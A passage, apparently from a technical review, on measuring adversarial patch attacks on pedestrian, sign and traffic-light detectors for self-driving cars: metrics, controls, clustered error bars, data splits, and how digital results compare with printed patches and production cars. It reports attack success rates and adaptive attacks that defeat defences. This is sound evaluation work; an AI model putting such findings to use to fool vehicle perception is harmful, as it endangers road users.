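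The empty street is easy to leave out, but testers need it to find false detections that could distort the results. For example, the detector may mistake a narrow tree for a pedestrian. If the tester then places the test pedestrian in front of that tree, the false box may remain even when the patch completely hides the pedestrian from the detector, and the tester would count a detection. Testers should drop such scenes from all four versions and report how many they dropped. Boxes elsewhere in the empty street give the normal rate of false detections.

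The kerbside poster needs a fifth version, with the patched poster and no people, because the detector may mistake the poster itself for a person. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* tested a patch of this kind, made for the detector YOLOv2, at random places in photographs without people. The score for "person" was 35% on YOLOv2, 23% on YOLOv3 and 2% on Mask R-CNN, where a higher score means more false detections of people. Adyolo, a defence that helps against patches that hide people, raised this score on five of the six detectors, which a test with only hidden pedestrians would not have shown.

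The choice of neutral patch also matters, since a plain black square did more harm than the optimised patches in one of the CompGTSRB settings. Random noise is a common choice, but at 30 metres it blurs to an even grey, while an adversarial patch keeps its coarse shapes. Cutting the adversarial patch into large blocks and shuffling them preserves the colours and some of the coarse contrast, but it may also preserve some of the adversarial effect. Testers can use two neutral patches to see how much the result depends on the choice.

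### One set of results, several measures

Suppose a tester makes all four versions of 1,000 scenes, each with one pedestrian, and finds no false detections at the pedestrian's position in the empty streets. The detector's misses are:

| Version | Pedestrians missed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 50 | 5% |
| Neutral patch | 90 | 9% |
| Adversarial patch | 240 | 24% |

The detector finds 950 pedestrians in the clean version but misses 200 of them when the adversarial patch is added. It misses another 40 in both versions and finds 10 only with the patch. The patch can lead to a new detection when the detector's confidence was already close to the threshold or when the patch adds contrast.

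The attack gain is 24% − 5% = 19 percentage points over the clean version and 24% − 9% = 15 points over the neutral one. Covering the jacket accounts for the other 4 points. The attack success rate, counted only where the detector found the clean pedestrian, is

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{200}{950} = 21.1\%.$$

All of these numbers are correct, but they measure different things. The 24% miss rate is how often the taxi would miss pedestrians if all of them had the patch. The gain is how much the patch adds to the failures that would happen without it, and the ASR is the chance that the patch hides someone the taxi would otherwise have detected.

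The gap between gain and ASR grows when the detector already misses many objects without a patch. Suppose it misses 400 of 1,000 clean pedestrians at night, and the patch hides 240 of the other 600 but makes 40 of the missed ones visible. The gain is 20 points, almost the same as before, but the ASR has nearly doubled to 40%. Reporting only the gain could therefore suggest that darkness hardly matters, while reporting only the ASR could suggest that it makes the patch nearly twice as effective. Yuan and Zhang report gain for patches that hide an object or suppress its correct label, because difficult views can cause these failures without any patch.

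Most patch studies instead report average precision (AP), and *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) still uses its mean as the primary measure. To calculate AP for one class, the software sorts the predicted boxes by confidence and works down the list. At each step it computes the precision $P$, the share of boxes so far that are correct, and the recall $R$, the share of real objects found so far:

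$$P = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}, \qquad R = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}.$$

Here $TP$ is the number of correct boxes, $FP$ the number of false boxes and $FN$ the number of objects not yet found. Average precision (AP) is the area under the precision-recall curve, and mean average precision (mAP) is the mean AP over classes.

Average precision (AP) depends on how the detector's boxes rank by confidence, not on any particular confidence threshold. If a patch lowers the confidence for every pedestrian from 0.85 to 0.45 and there are no false boxes, the ranking is unchanged and AP stays at 100%, but a taxi that ignores boxes below 0.5 would now miss every pedestrian. AP can also fall when the detector misses no one. If it finds all 100 pedestrians but also reports 100 imaginary ones with higher confidence, AP falls to 50% under the usual rule for smoothing the precision-recall curve.

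*Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* measures how much the patch lowers the objectness score, the detector's estimate that a box contains any object. This measure picks up weak effects, but it also counts reductions even when the detector still finds the object.

Counting missed objects and false detections separately is more useful for a driving test. *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection* (2026) reports both alongside mAP for radar images. With its patch, the detector missed 41% of the objects and produced about one false detection per image.

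### When does a pedestrian count as missed?

Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection*, argue that AP and ASR both exaggerate the danger of patches. A patch may cause the detector to draw one box around a pedestrian's head and another around the legs, instead of a single box around the whole person. If neither box reaches an IoU of 0.5 with the true box, the usual rule records a miss, although a car might well brake for either one.

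The Practical Attack Success Rate (PASR) is the share of images in which at least one pedestrian is hidden. A pedestrian counts as hidden only if no predicted box overlaps them at all. The rate covers only images in which the detector found at least one pedestrian before the patch was added.

The table shows how this changes the results for T-SEA, an earlier patch method. Cao and colleagues made the patch with YOLOv2 and averaged the results over seven other detectors.

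| Images | ASR | PASR |
|---|---|---|
| INRIA, photographs of people | 53.4% | 24.5% |
| COCO, everyday photographs of people | 52.2% | 31.0% |
| Seven driving datasets | 40.0% | 35.9% |

PASR, the new measure, is roughly half the attack success rate (ASR) on INRIA and two fifths lower than ASR on COCO, but the two differ little on driving images. When Cao and colleagues made the T-SEA patch with other detectors, PASR was usually higher than ASR on the driving datasets.

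This is probably because PASR combines a strict rule for each pedestrian with a lenient rule for each image. If every pedestrian has a 10% chance of disappearing, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of five disappears is $1 - 0.9^5 = 41\%$. Busy streets therefore raise PASR even if the patch is no stronger. This problem doesn't arise when each image has one designated pedestrian, as in the taxi example.

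Cao and colleagues also tested random patterns, which serve as neutral patches. These are their results on the detector Faster R-CNN, averaged over eight datasets, for patches made with YOLOv2:

| Patch | mAP (lower means a stronger patch) | ASR | PASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pattern | 82.5% | 17.0% | 23.1% |
| NAP | 65.0% | 34.4% | 43.1% |
| T-SEA | 53.4% | 32.4% | 26.0% |
| Cao and colleagues' own patch | 27.0% | 52.6% | 47.5% |

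T-SEA looks clearly stronger than NAP by mAP, but its PASR is only 3 points above the random pattern's, while NAP's is 20 points above. T-SEA evidently degrades many detection boxes on this detector without removing them. The random pattern alone reaches a PASR of 23%, so quoting PASR without a control can be misleading.

Cao and colleagues assume that any overlapping box will make the car slow down, which seems too generous. Suppose a patch shrinks the box to the top 80 centimetres of a 1.7-metre pedestrian 9 metres away. The IoU is 0.47, which counts as a miss under ASR but a detection under PASR. For a camera 1.5 metres above a flat road with a focal length of 1,200 pixels, the pedestrian's feet are 200 pixels below the horizon, but the bottom of the shrunken box is only 80 pixels below it. Software that estimates distance from the bottom of the box would place the pedestrian at 22.5 metres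 and might brake too late. PASR can also miss a failure in a crowd, where a neighbour's box may overlap a pedestrian the detector has lost. Reporting miss rates under both overlap rules would show how many failures depend on the choice of rule.

In a sequence of images, how long a failure lasts also matters. Cao and colleagues filmed a pedestrian from a car approaching at about 7 km/h and recorded the longest run of frames without a detection. This run lasted 69 frames, or 2.3 seconds, with their own printed patch, compared with 5 to 12 frames for three older patches. The detector found the pedestrian reliably when a blank sheet of paper was used as the control. At 30 km/h the car would cover the same distance in about half a second, so reports of the duration need to include the speed.

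### Measuring defences, and attacks that anticipate them

Many defences find the patch and paint over it before the detector processes the image. Researchers have sometimes judged these defences by how accurately they find the patch. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* compared this accuracy with how well the detector then found the people in the image. The table shows results for T-SEA patches, where overlap is the IoU between the area a defence marks and the real patch.

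| Defence | Overlap | AP for people |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 37% |
| NAPGuard | 77% | 79% |
| PAD | 24% | 74% |
| Adyolo | 22% | 56% |
| NutNet | 18% | 68% |

PAD and Adyolo locate the patch about equally well, but the detector performs far better after PAD. One reason is that PAD often covers background along with the patch, which lowers its overlap with the patch but doesn't necessarily hide a person. Across all attacks, NutNet had the highest AP for people, at 77% compared with 31% without a defence, even though its overlap was only average. The study therefore recommends judging a defence by the AP of the attacked object. Because AP has weaknesses, it would also be useful to report the miss rate at the car's own threshold.

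Averages can hide weak results here too. PAD's overall AP of 76% was almost as high as NutNet's, but its worst result was 41%, compared with 56% for NutNet. PAD also took about 30 seconds per image, which is too slow for use in a moving car.

Defences should run on all four versions of an image, because they can also damage clean images. On images without patches, AP for people was 92.7% with no defence, 89.4% with NutNet and 86.6% with DIFFender, which repaints the patch with a diffusion model. In the outdoor tests, PAD sometimes misidentified people as patches and covered them.

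The rankings may not carry over to driving images. The study's images are only 416 by 416 pixels. Cao and colleagues found that PAD lowered their patch's PASR from 23% to 18% on INRIA but raised it from 38% to 51% on KITTI, a driving dataset with wider images and smaller pedestrians.

All of these results come from patches made without regard to the defence. Adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence, got past many of the defences in the *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* comparison. They easily defeated SAC, which segments the image to find the patch, while PAD largely resisted them. But PAD gives an attacker no usable gradient, the signal that normally guides changes to a patch, so the researchers had to attack it indirectly. Its resistance may partly reflect a weaker attack.

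A tester can't answer this question for a new defence with a fixed collection of patched images, because the patches were made before the defence. The tester has to make new adversarial versions for each defence and label them accordingly, but can keep the other three versions the same.

### Why 68,796 images may be worth 279

Pairing makes the results more precise. In the worked example, 200 pedestrians disappear with the patch and 10 reappear, so if the 1,000 scenes are independent, the standard error of the 19-point gain is

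$$\sqrt{\frac{0.200 + 0.010 - 0.19^2}{1{,}000}} = 1.3 \text{ points},$$

and the 95% confidence interval runs from 16.4 to 21.6 points. With different scenes for the clean and patched versions, the standard error would be 1.5 points, and the tester would need about a third more images for the same precision. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends the same pairing when two language models answer the same questions.

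Images of the same street are not independent. If a sign stands in deep shade, the patch on it may fail in every view, so the hundredth view adds little information to the first. Medical researchers have the same problem when they recruit many patients from a few clinics, and the formula they use to account for it applies here.

Let the result in view $j$ of scene $i$ be $y_{ij} = \mu + a_i + e_{ij}$. The term $a_i$ is the same for all views of the scene and has variance $b$ between scenes, while $e_{ij}$ differs from view to view and has variance $w$. The within-scene correlation, as *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in primary care patients with type 2 diabetes* defines it for clinics, is

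$$\rho = \frac{b}{b+w}.$$

Averaging over $m$ views reduces $w$ but not $b$, so the mean of one scene has variance $b + w/m$. With $k$ scenes and $\sigma^2 = b + w$, the variance of the overall mean is

$$\frac{1}{k}\left(b + \frac{w}{m}\right) = \frac{\sigma^2}{km}\,\big[1 + (m-1)\rho\big].$$

For $km$ independent images it would be $\sigma^2/(km)$. The factor in square brackets is the design effect, and dividing the number of images by it gives the effective sample size. AdvScene's Waymo test has 28 scenes with 2,457 views each. With an assumed correlation of 0.1, the effective sample size is

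$$\frac{68{,}796}{1 + 2{,}456 \times 0.1} = \frac{68{,}796}{246.6} \approx 279.$$

If the measured success rate were 30%, the margin of error would be 0.3 percentage points if all images were treated as independent, but 5.4 points with 279 independent images.

More views of the same scenes hardly help. Even with infinitely many, the effective size could not exceed $k/\rho = 280$. The table compares ways to spend the effort, again with a correlation of 0.1:

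| Scenes | Views per scene | Images | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 2,457 | 68,796 | 279 |
| 28 | 100 | 2,800 | 257 |
| 56 | 50 | 2,800 | 475 |
| 280 | 10 | 2,800 | 1,474 |

The dense views trace where in each scene the patch works, but the effective sample size is small for claims about streets in general.

The correlation of 0.1 is only an assumption. A correlation of 0.01 would give an effective size of about 2,700, and 0.3 would give 93. *Intraclass Correlation and Variance in the Characteristics of Primary Care Patients* lists measured correlations for 39 patient characteristics so that others can plan their studies. A similar list for patch tests would let testers decide, before they start recording, how many streets they need.

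Testers can resample by scene instead of using the formula. From the 28 scenes, the software draws 28 at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It keeps all views and all four versions of each drawn scene together and recalculates the attack gain. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the 95% confidence interval. *Randomized Controlled Trials without Data Retention* (2021) describes this cluster bootstrap as one of the most robust corrections for dependent data.

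With few scenes, the interval can still be too narrow. *Handling Missing Responses under Cluster Dependence with Applications to Language Model Evaluation* (2025) suggests the wild cluster bootstrap for such cases. Its simplest form keeps every scene and randomly flips the sign of each scene's deviation from the overall mean.

The correction can be large even with many more groups. On a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 texts, Miller found that accounting for questions that shared a text tripled the standard error. Miller recommends reporting the number of groups next to the number of questions, and a patch study can likewise report the number of scenes next to the number of images. If the 1,000 images in the worked example came from 20 crossings with 50 images each, and the paired differences within each crossing had a correlation of 0.1, the interval for the gain would widen to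 12.7 to 25.3 points.

### Keeping the test images separate

A patch usually works best on the images used to make it, so testing it on those images overstates its strength. Near-duplicates cause the same problem. For example, if a team makes a patch with every second frame of a drive and tests it on the frames in between, the test images still show the same street. All frames from a scene should therefore go to either patch-making or testing. *Evaluating machine learning models in non-standard settings* (2023) compared ordinary random splits of grouped data with splits that keep each group together, and found in simulations that the random splits gave overly optimistic results.

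If a team tests 20 patches on the same scenes and reports the strongest, part of that patch's lead is due to luck. The team should therefore choose the patch on one set of scenes and measure its success rate on another.

Defences that learn from patched images need even more separation between training and test data. The 94,000 images in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* come from only 1,000 positive photographs, plus background photographs for patches that imitate people. Of these images, 60% are for training and 40% for testing. If the images were split at random, a photograph with 94 patched copies would have about 56 in the training set and 38 in the test set. A defence could then benefit from having already seen the same background.

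The study kept some attack methods out of the training data. After retraining, Adyolo reached an AP of 71% to 79% on five kinds of patch included in that data, but only 22% and 38% on two kinds that were left out. The two omitted kinds had also been harder for it before retraining, so their absence from the training data does not explain the whole gap.

Datasets with different names can contain the same streets. Of the seven driving datasets that Cao and colleagues used, one consists of the frames just before those in another, one is a subset of another, and a third pair comes from the same company's recordings. The seven are closer to four independent sources, so an average over all seven counts some streets twice.

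AdvScene is a deliberate exception. Its attacker prepares for one place, so the patch has to be made and tested in the same scene. Yuan and Zhang instead separate the views, using different ones to make the patch, attach it and measure its effect. Testers who do the same should say so in the dataset's documentation.

### What to record for every image

Many of these checks are impossible later if the dataset contains only pictures and boxes. A useful record would include the following:

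| Record | What it allows |
|---|---|
| Scene, source photograph or recording, position and time | Splitting and resampling by scene |
| Conditions from the operational design domain | Weighting the results for service |
| Version of the image and random seed | Matching the four versions |
| Camera position, direction, focal length, image centre and lens distortion | Rendering the same view again or photographing it |
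| Road user's model, pose, distance, true box and visible share | Separating missed pedestrians from hidden ones |
| Patch file, real size, carrier, corner positions and mask | Repeating the placement |
| Relighting values, blur, noise and compression | Finding errors in the rendering |
| Images, detector and any defence used to make the patch | Detecting leakage and identifying adaptive attacks |
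| Detector version, input size, confidence threshold and non-maximum suppression setting | Repeating the measurement |
| All predicted boxes with their confidence, including those below the threshold | Calculating any measure afterwards |

Software can record most of this while it makes the image. The last row takes little space and lets another team apply a threshold of 0.5 instead of 0.4, or the rule of Cao and colleagues, without running the detector again, which settles many disputes about measures. Ideally, the boxes should be saved before non-maximum suppression, because that step can change which box survives.

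The record should also list which scenes testers removed and why. If they drop every scene in which the detector misses the clean pedestrian, the miss rate on the remaining clean images is necessarily zero, and nobody can recover the true attack gain.

Images should stay at their original resolution and in a lossless format, such as PNG, because later analysis cannot restore lost detail in the pattern.

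## Do digital results agree with printed patches?

Digital tests usually overstate how well printed patches work, but they sometimes understate it. Few studies have compared digital and printed results closely enough to show why.

### What a fair comparison needs

A fair comparison changes only whether the patch is printed or digital. For the taxi, a tester could put a dummy in a jacket at the crossing and photograph it with and without the printed patch. The tester would then paste the digital patch into the photograph without one and run the same detector, with the same confidence threshold, on both patched images. Distance, angle and light would be the same in both. The tester should repeat these steps with a neutral patch.

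Studies should report results for each distance, angle and lighting condition as well as on average, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out in the overall rate, as they did in Yuan and Zhang's matched pairs.

Digital and printed results can agree in their rates, in their rankings and on individual cases. Suppose the detector misses 40 of 100 dummies with the printed patch and 40 with the digital one. The rates agree perfectly, but the two sets of 40 may differ. If 30 dummies are in both sets, the outcome is the same in 80 of the 100 pairs. Chance alone would produce agreement in 52% of pairs ($0.4 \times 0.4 + 0.6 \times 0.6$). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

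$$\kappa = \frac{0.80 - 0.52}{1 - 0.52} = 0.58,$$

where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give.

The kind of agreement that matters depends on how the tester uses the result. To estimate how often the taxi would miss patched pedestrians, the tester needs a digital miss rate that matches the printed one. To choose which of 20 patches to print, the tester only needs digital and printed results to rank the patches in the same order, even if every digital rate is double the printed one. Using digital failures to identify particular dangerous crossings requires the two to agree case by case, which none of the studies below measured.

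### A thousand photographs of printed patches

*APRICOT* (Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2019) introduced the first public dataset of printed patches in everyday surroundings. Twenty volunteers used their phones to take 1,011 photos of 60 patches, indoors and outdoors. Each patch was about 25 centimetres across and was meant to make one of three detectors report an object that wasn't there, such as a person or a bottle.

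For the digital test, the researchers pasted each patch into 15 ordinary photographs. The table shows how often a detector reported the intended object on the patch with a confidence above 0.3.

| Patch made with | Tested on | Digital | Printed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | Faster R-CNN | 50% | 17% |
| RetinaNet | RetinaNet | 39% | 3% |
| SSD | SSD | 23% | 6% |
| Faster R-CNN | RetinaNet | 37% | 5% |
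| SSD | Faster R-CNN | 8% | 14% |

Most rates fell steeply, but the last one rose. The rise may be partly due to chance, because it is based on only 20 patches, each of which appears in many images.

Digital and printed results agreed more closely on the ranking than on the rates. The rank correlation between them is about 0.64 over all nine pairings of patch and detector, and about 0.80 if a false detection of any object on the patch counts.

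Part of the drop has causes other than printing. The digital patches filled 5% to 25% of the image, while the printed ones typically filled about 2%. Larger patches worked better in the digital test, so the printed ones would probably have done worse even if printed perfectly. The backgrounds also differed. The detectors often reported square patches as kites and round ones as doughnuts. A plain piece of card might have caused the same errors, but the study didn't include neutral patches.

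The collection has further gaps for driving tests. It contains no patches designed to hide a pedestrian, and the photographs come from phones, not car cameras. The researchers couldn't measure the viewing angle, so three people judged it by eye and all agreed on only about 70% of the images. They judged the angle to be beyond 45° in only about 15 photographs.

The original labels gave only a box around each patch. *Segment and Complete* (2021) added masks that trace the patch's outline. A tester could use these masks to paste each digital patch over its own print, creating matched printed and digital versions of each photograph, at least for the three quarters where the card is flat.

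### Rankings that change between tests

Two digital tests can rank the same models differently, even before anyone prints a patch. In *On the Real-World Adversarial Robustness of Real-Time Semantic Segmentation Models*, Rossolini, Nesti and colleagues (2022) tested three networks that assign a class to every pixel. They pasted patches into photographs from Cityscapes, a collection of German street scenes, and also put patches on billboards in the driving simulator CARLA. They measured accuracy by intersection over union (IoU), averaged over all classes. The table gives the mean IoU with a random pattern minus the mean IoU with an adversarial patch, so a higher number means that the adversarial patch did more harm.

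| Network | Small overlay | Large overlay | CARLA billboard, mean of three scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICNet | 0.14 | 0.32 | 0.03 |
| BiSeNet | 0.19 | 0.43 | 0.04 |
| DDRNet | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.07 |

DDRNet was the most robust network in the overlay test and the least robust in CARLA, so a team that used the overlays to choose a network might have chosen the wrong one for roadside billboards. But the two tests differed in several ways. Rossolini and colleagues pasted the overlays near the centre of the photograph, where a billboard rarely appears. They also had to retrain the networks for CARLA's images, and they included the patch area in the CARLA score but not in the overlay score.

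They then printed a patch for ICNet as a one-by-two-metre poster and filmed it from an approaching car. The poster changed a large area of the network's output, while a random poster did not. The errors stayed near the poster and grew as the car approached, and in the earlier frames under 15% of the pixels outside the poster changed class. The video had no labels, so the researchers compared each output with the output after painting the poster white. This measure can't be converted into mean IoU, so the study can't establish whether the overlay or the simulator better predicted the size of the effect. However, the simulated and printed tests both suggest a weaker, more local effect than the large overlays do.

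The ranking of patches can also depend on the measure. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* compares a patch on a car's roof with strips laid around the car. One of its measures is how far the detector's objectness score falls. The results for printed patches in the table are for two parked cars in sunlight.

| Patch | Digital: fall in objectness | Digital: mean average precision | Printed: fall in objectness |
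|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 56% | – |
| On the roof | 73% | 6.0% | 75% and 72% |
| Around the car | 86% | 7.5% | 57% and 25% |

When measured by objectness, the strips are stronger than the roof patch in the digital test but weaker in print. There is no such reversal with mean average precision, because the roof patch is already slightly ahead in the digital test.

The roof patch lost almost none of its effect when printed, while the strips lost a third to two thirds of theirs. According to the study, this is because the strips only work if they lie in exactly the right place. That is plausible, but the printed results varied a lot even for the roof patch. In a car park, it lowered objectness by 79% in one setting and by only 25% in another.

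The comparison isn't fully matched, either. The digital figure is the average fall per image, while the printed figure compares average results from separate recordings with and without the patch. The caption of the printed results also cites an earlier study by Du and colleagues, so it is unclear whether both tests used the same patches.

Some physical tests are too small to confirm or refute a digital result. Shrestha and colleagues measured a success rate of 0.121 for vehicle decals in simulation, after subtracting the effect of a control decal of the same size. Their printed decals had no detectable effect, but the test could only show that the true rate was below 0.133, so it could not rule out the simulated rate. For comparison, zero successes in 21 independent attempts would give the same upper limit at 95% confidence. If the true rate were 0.121, 21 attempts would produce no successes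 about 7% of the time. Ruling out a rate half that size would take about 49 attempts without a success.

Other studies report no physical success rate. In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) give thorough digital results for their method, AdvAD. On everyday photographs, mean average precision across three detectors was 50% with a plain white patch and 28% with theirs. For CARLA and for printed patches, they show only example pictures. They conclude that the patch keeps a high success rate in the physical world, but they give no numbers that would let readers check the rate, the ranking or the individual cases.

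### Real light and its digital imitation

*Breaking the Illusion*, published in 2024, comes closer to a fair comparison. The researchers arranged six objects indoors, including a bottle, a cup and a tennis racket, and tested a patch meant to suppress every detection in the scene. They changed one condition at a time, first physically and then digitally.

Changing the patch's angle or size had similar effects in the digital and printed tests. Tilting the patch by up to 40° about either of two axes weakened it only slightly, but turning it more than 20° about the third axis removed its effect. Larger patches suppressed more detections. The digital patch was stronger throughout, so the digital test reproduced these trends but overstated how often the printed patch suppressed detections.

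The digital and printed patches responded differently to changes in light. The researchers fixed the camera's exposure and made the room brighter. The digital patch worked equally well at every brightness, while the printed one worked in dimmer light but stopped working once the picture was overexposed.

They then lit the scene with a coloured lamp and trained a small neural network to find the digital colour change that best imitated it. Mean average precision was 0.40 under the real lamp and 0.14 in the digital imitation, so the patch appeared to work in the edited picture but failed in the room. Across the lamp's range of colours, the printed patch failed from blue to magenta, a wide band, while the digital patch was only slightly affected, and at different hues.

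Besides changing the hue, a lamp's light reflects differently from paper, glass and leaves, and one colour adjustment for the whole image can't reproduce that. This matters for the taxi at night, when street lamps, shop signs and brake lights may all colour the same jacket. But the result comes from one patch in a single scene with six objects, so losing or regaining one object changes the score considerably. The gap outdoors could be quite different.

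### From one detector to a working car

Agreement between digital and printed results on single images does not show how a car will behave. *Fool the Stoplight* tests the same kind of attack on public datasets and with a moving vehicle. The researchers placed a patch under a traffic light to make the detector report a red light as green. The digital attacks worked on all four datasets, though the study gives no success rates for them.

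The first printed test used photographs of a mobile traffic light of the kind found at roadworks. In the digital test, one patch had made the detector report a red light as green. With the printed version, the detector reported neither red nor green. Counting only missed red lights would hide this difference, although a car might stop for an unknown light and drive through a green one.

They then put patches in a closed test area, where an automated car drove towards the lights. Its software combined several cameras, a detailed map and results from earlier frames. If a light disappeared, the software treated its state as unknown. When two lights applied to the same lane, a patch under one of them did not affect the decision.

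At junctions with a single light, the patch barely lowered the software's confidence under a clear sky, but under cloud it sometimes made the software read red as green. In some runs the car drove on without slowing. When the car was closer than about 7 metres, the software occasionally alternated between red and green, so the car switched between driving on and braking hard. Within 2 metres the software always recognised the red light, but by then the car could only stop beyond the line.

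This traffic-light patch became weaker at close range, while the segmentation poster became stronger, so testers can't correct digital results with one rule for distance. The study describes its road results without counting them, so it supports the claim that such failures are possible but doesn't estimate how often they occur.

Production cars provide a harder test because their software is secret. In 2019, *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* reported that printed signs consistently fooled one commercial system. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested more widely, using four recent cars from leading brands. They reproduced three published methods for hiding signs, called RP2, SIB and FTE, and made patches with two public detectors. Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised speed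 limits, so each method had ten chances to succeed:

| Method | Success reported earlier on other research models | Successes on production cars |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |

The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. The method with the best earlier results never worked. Both successes were on the same car's stop-sign recognition, where the patches worked in all three runs. That is far more often than expected from the earlier rates, although three successes in three runs are compatible with a true rate as low as 37%. Earlier tests therefore overstated the danger for most of the cars and understated it for one. The original studies had also used printed patches, so printing can't be the main reason for the gap.

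### Why a car can remember a sign

Wang, Xie and colleagues found one possible reason when they showed each car a sign for one second, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still remembered it. To hide a sign from such a car, a patch has to work during every stretch of the approach that is long enough for the car to store the sign. If $f_j$ is the chance that it works in stretch $j$, and the stretches are independent, the chance of hiding the sign throughout is

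$$P(\text{hidden}) = f_1 \times f_2 \times \dots \times f_m.$$

For printed patches tested on the research models they were made for, this calculation lowered the success rate from 57% to 7% for RP2, from 87% to 45% for SIB and from 48% to 5% for FTE. The FTE patch hid the sign in 89% of frames within 5 metres but in only 3% between 15 and 20 metres, where the car would have stored the sign.

The same memory makes false signs more dangerous, because one convincing stretch of frames is enough. SIB's calculated success rate on models it was not designed for was 12% for hiding a sign and 64% for making a false one appear. A test that averages over frames can therefore overstate or understate the danger, depending on whether the patch is meant to hide a sign or create a false one.

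Differences between the detectors must matter as well as memory, because the car that was fooled had memory and the car without it resisted every attack.

Wang, Xie and colleagues drove at 5 mph for safety, which may also have protected the cars from the patches. If storing a sign takes one second, a car has about 13 chances to store it during a 30-metre approach at 5 mph, but only about two at 30 mph. A patch that works 90% of the time in each second would hide the sign for the whole approach 24% of the time at 5 mph and 79% of the time at 30 mph. The difference would be smaller if the patch's failures tend to occur together.

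### Where the disagreement arises

A patch passes through several stages between the digital file and the car's decision. Researchers have measured an effect at each stage, but seldom while holding everything else constant.

| Stage | Measured effect | Main limit of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Print | Restricting patches to a printer's colours raised their success on three of six standard segmentation networks and lowered it on two of four detectors (Shrestha and colleagues) | Measured in simulation |
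| Light | Mean average precision of 0.40 under a real coloured lamp, 0.14 in its imitation (*Breaking the Illusion*) | One indoor scene |
| Geometry | In close, steep views, overlays predicted about 60% success and prints reached 0.19% (Yuan and Zhang) | One classifier |
| Camera | Overexposure removed the printed patch's effect (*Breaking the Illusion*) | Exposure fixed by hand |
| Model | The same kind of print succeeded in 17% of photographs on one detector and in none on another (Braunegg and colleagues) | Patches made for the first detector |
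| Processing over time | Three of four cars remembered a sign for a minute (Wang, Xie and colleagues) | Effect on success rates calculated, not measured |

The effects of print, light and camera are the hardest to separate. *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* attributes the weakness of its printed patches to both the printer's colours and noise. The pixel values of a photographed patch vary noticeably within a short time, even in controlled conditions. The paper doesn't report how much each cause contributes. A tester could find out by scanning the print and pasting the scan into the photograph. If the scan works as well as the original file, the printed patch's weakness comes from the light or the camera.

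The car's own software probably causes the largest differences between digital and printed results, at least for signs. A rendering error of a few percentage points matters little if the car only needs to detect the sign clearly once. When a pedestrian steps out at close range, the car has less time to recover, so rendering errors matter more.

### Does a more realistic image predict better?

More realistic images often predict results with printed patches better, but not under all conditions. Patches had much lower success rates on REAP's real photographs than on drawn signs. Yuan and Zhang's 3D reconstruction was far more accurate than overlays in close, steep views, but less accurate beyond 3 metres.

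Visual similarity is also a poor test of whether a digital image will affect a detector the way its physical counterpart does. In the coloured-light experiment, the researchers chose the best digital match they could find, but the detector still reacted differently to it.

The choice of hues in a realistic palette also affects the result. When Shrestha and colleagues compared palettes with the same number of colours, lightness and colourfulness but different hues, net success ranged from 0.035 to 0.136. Replacing one printer's palette with a generic set of "printable" colours could therefore give a quite different result, even if both look equally plausible.

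Visual detail helps when it reproduces something the patch's effect depends on. The effect of a patch on a jacket at dusk may depend on the exposure and the colour of the lamps. For a billboard, the angle and the size in pixels may matter more than the texture of the road. Testers can use a small set of matched pairs of digital and printed results to find which of these are wrong in a rendering, then fix those instead of making the whole street look better.

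## Using the results in track tests, road tests and approval

A digital test of the taxi's 432 cells produces a short list of predicted failures and a much longer list of predicted passes. Someone has to check some of these predictions with real cameras and brakes and printed patches before a manufacturer uses them to change the braking software or an authority accepts them as evidence. It makes sense to replace only a few simulated parts at a time, because the cause of an unexpected result is then easier to find.

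### From a dataset to the road

| Stage | What is real | What it can confirm | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital dataset | The detector | Which patches and conditions cause missed or false detections | Whether the errors affect driving |
| Closed-loop simulation | The driving software | Whether an error lasts long enough to change braking or steering | Delays in the real computer, camera and brakes |
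| Hardware in the loop | The car's computer, sometimes its camera | Frame rate, delays and image processing | Light on a printed surface, and how the car moves |
| Vehicle in the loop | The whole car, with virtual road users | Braking and steering on a real surface | Whether a printed patch acts like the inserted one |
| Test track | Car, printed patch and dummy | The whole chain from ink to brakes | Streets and weather that the track can't offer |
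| Public road | Traffic and weather as well | Ordinary performance and false alarms | The effect of patches |

In a hardware-in-the-loop test, the tester can feed rendered images straight into the car's computer. This gives the true frame rate, which defences such as the tracking version of AdROD depend on.

The tester can also point the car's camera at a screen, which adds a real lens and sensor but introduces new errors. A screen is far dimmer than a sunlit jacket and too close to be in focus. The wide-angle camera described earlier, focused at 20 metres, would blur a screen half a metre away by almost 5 pixels, compared with less than a fifth of a pixel for a jacket at 9 metres. Without a corrective lens, this extra blur might make the patch fail on the screen even if it would work on the street.

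In a vehicle-in-the-loop test, the real car drives while software adds virtual road users to its sensor data. *MetAdv* supports this mix of real and virtual elements. Inserting a patched pedestrian into live camera images requires very accurate tracking of the car. A one-degree error in the car's estimated heading shifts an inserted pedestrian 30 metres away sideways by about their own width.

Testers normally combine a printed patch with a moving car only on a test track, because on a public road other cars' cameras would capture the patch too. A driver behind the test car also wouldn't expect it to brake for a stop sign printed on a T-shirt. Testing a patch that hides people would mean putting a person in front of a car that may not detect them. The traffic-light experiments in *Fool the Stoplight* took place in a closed area for similar reasons.

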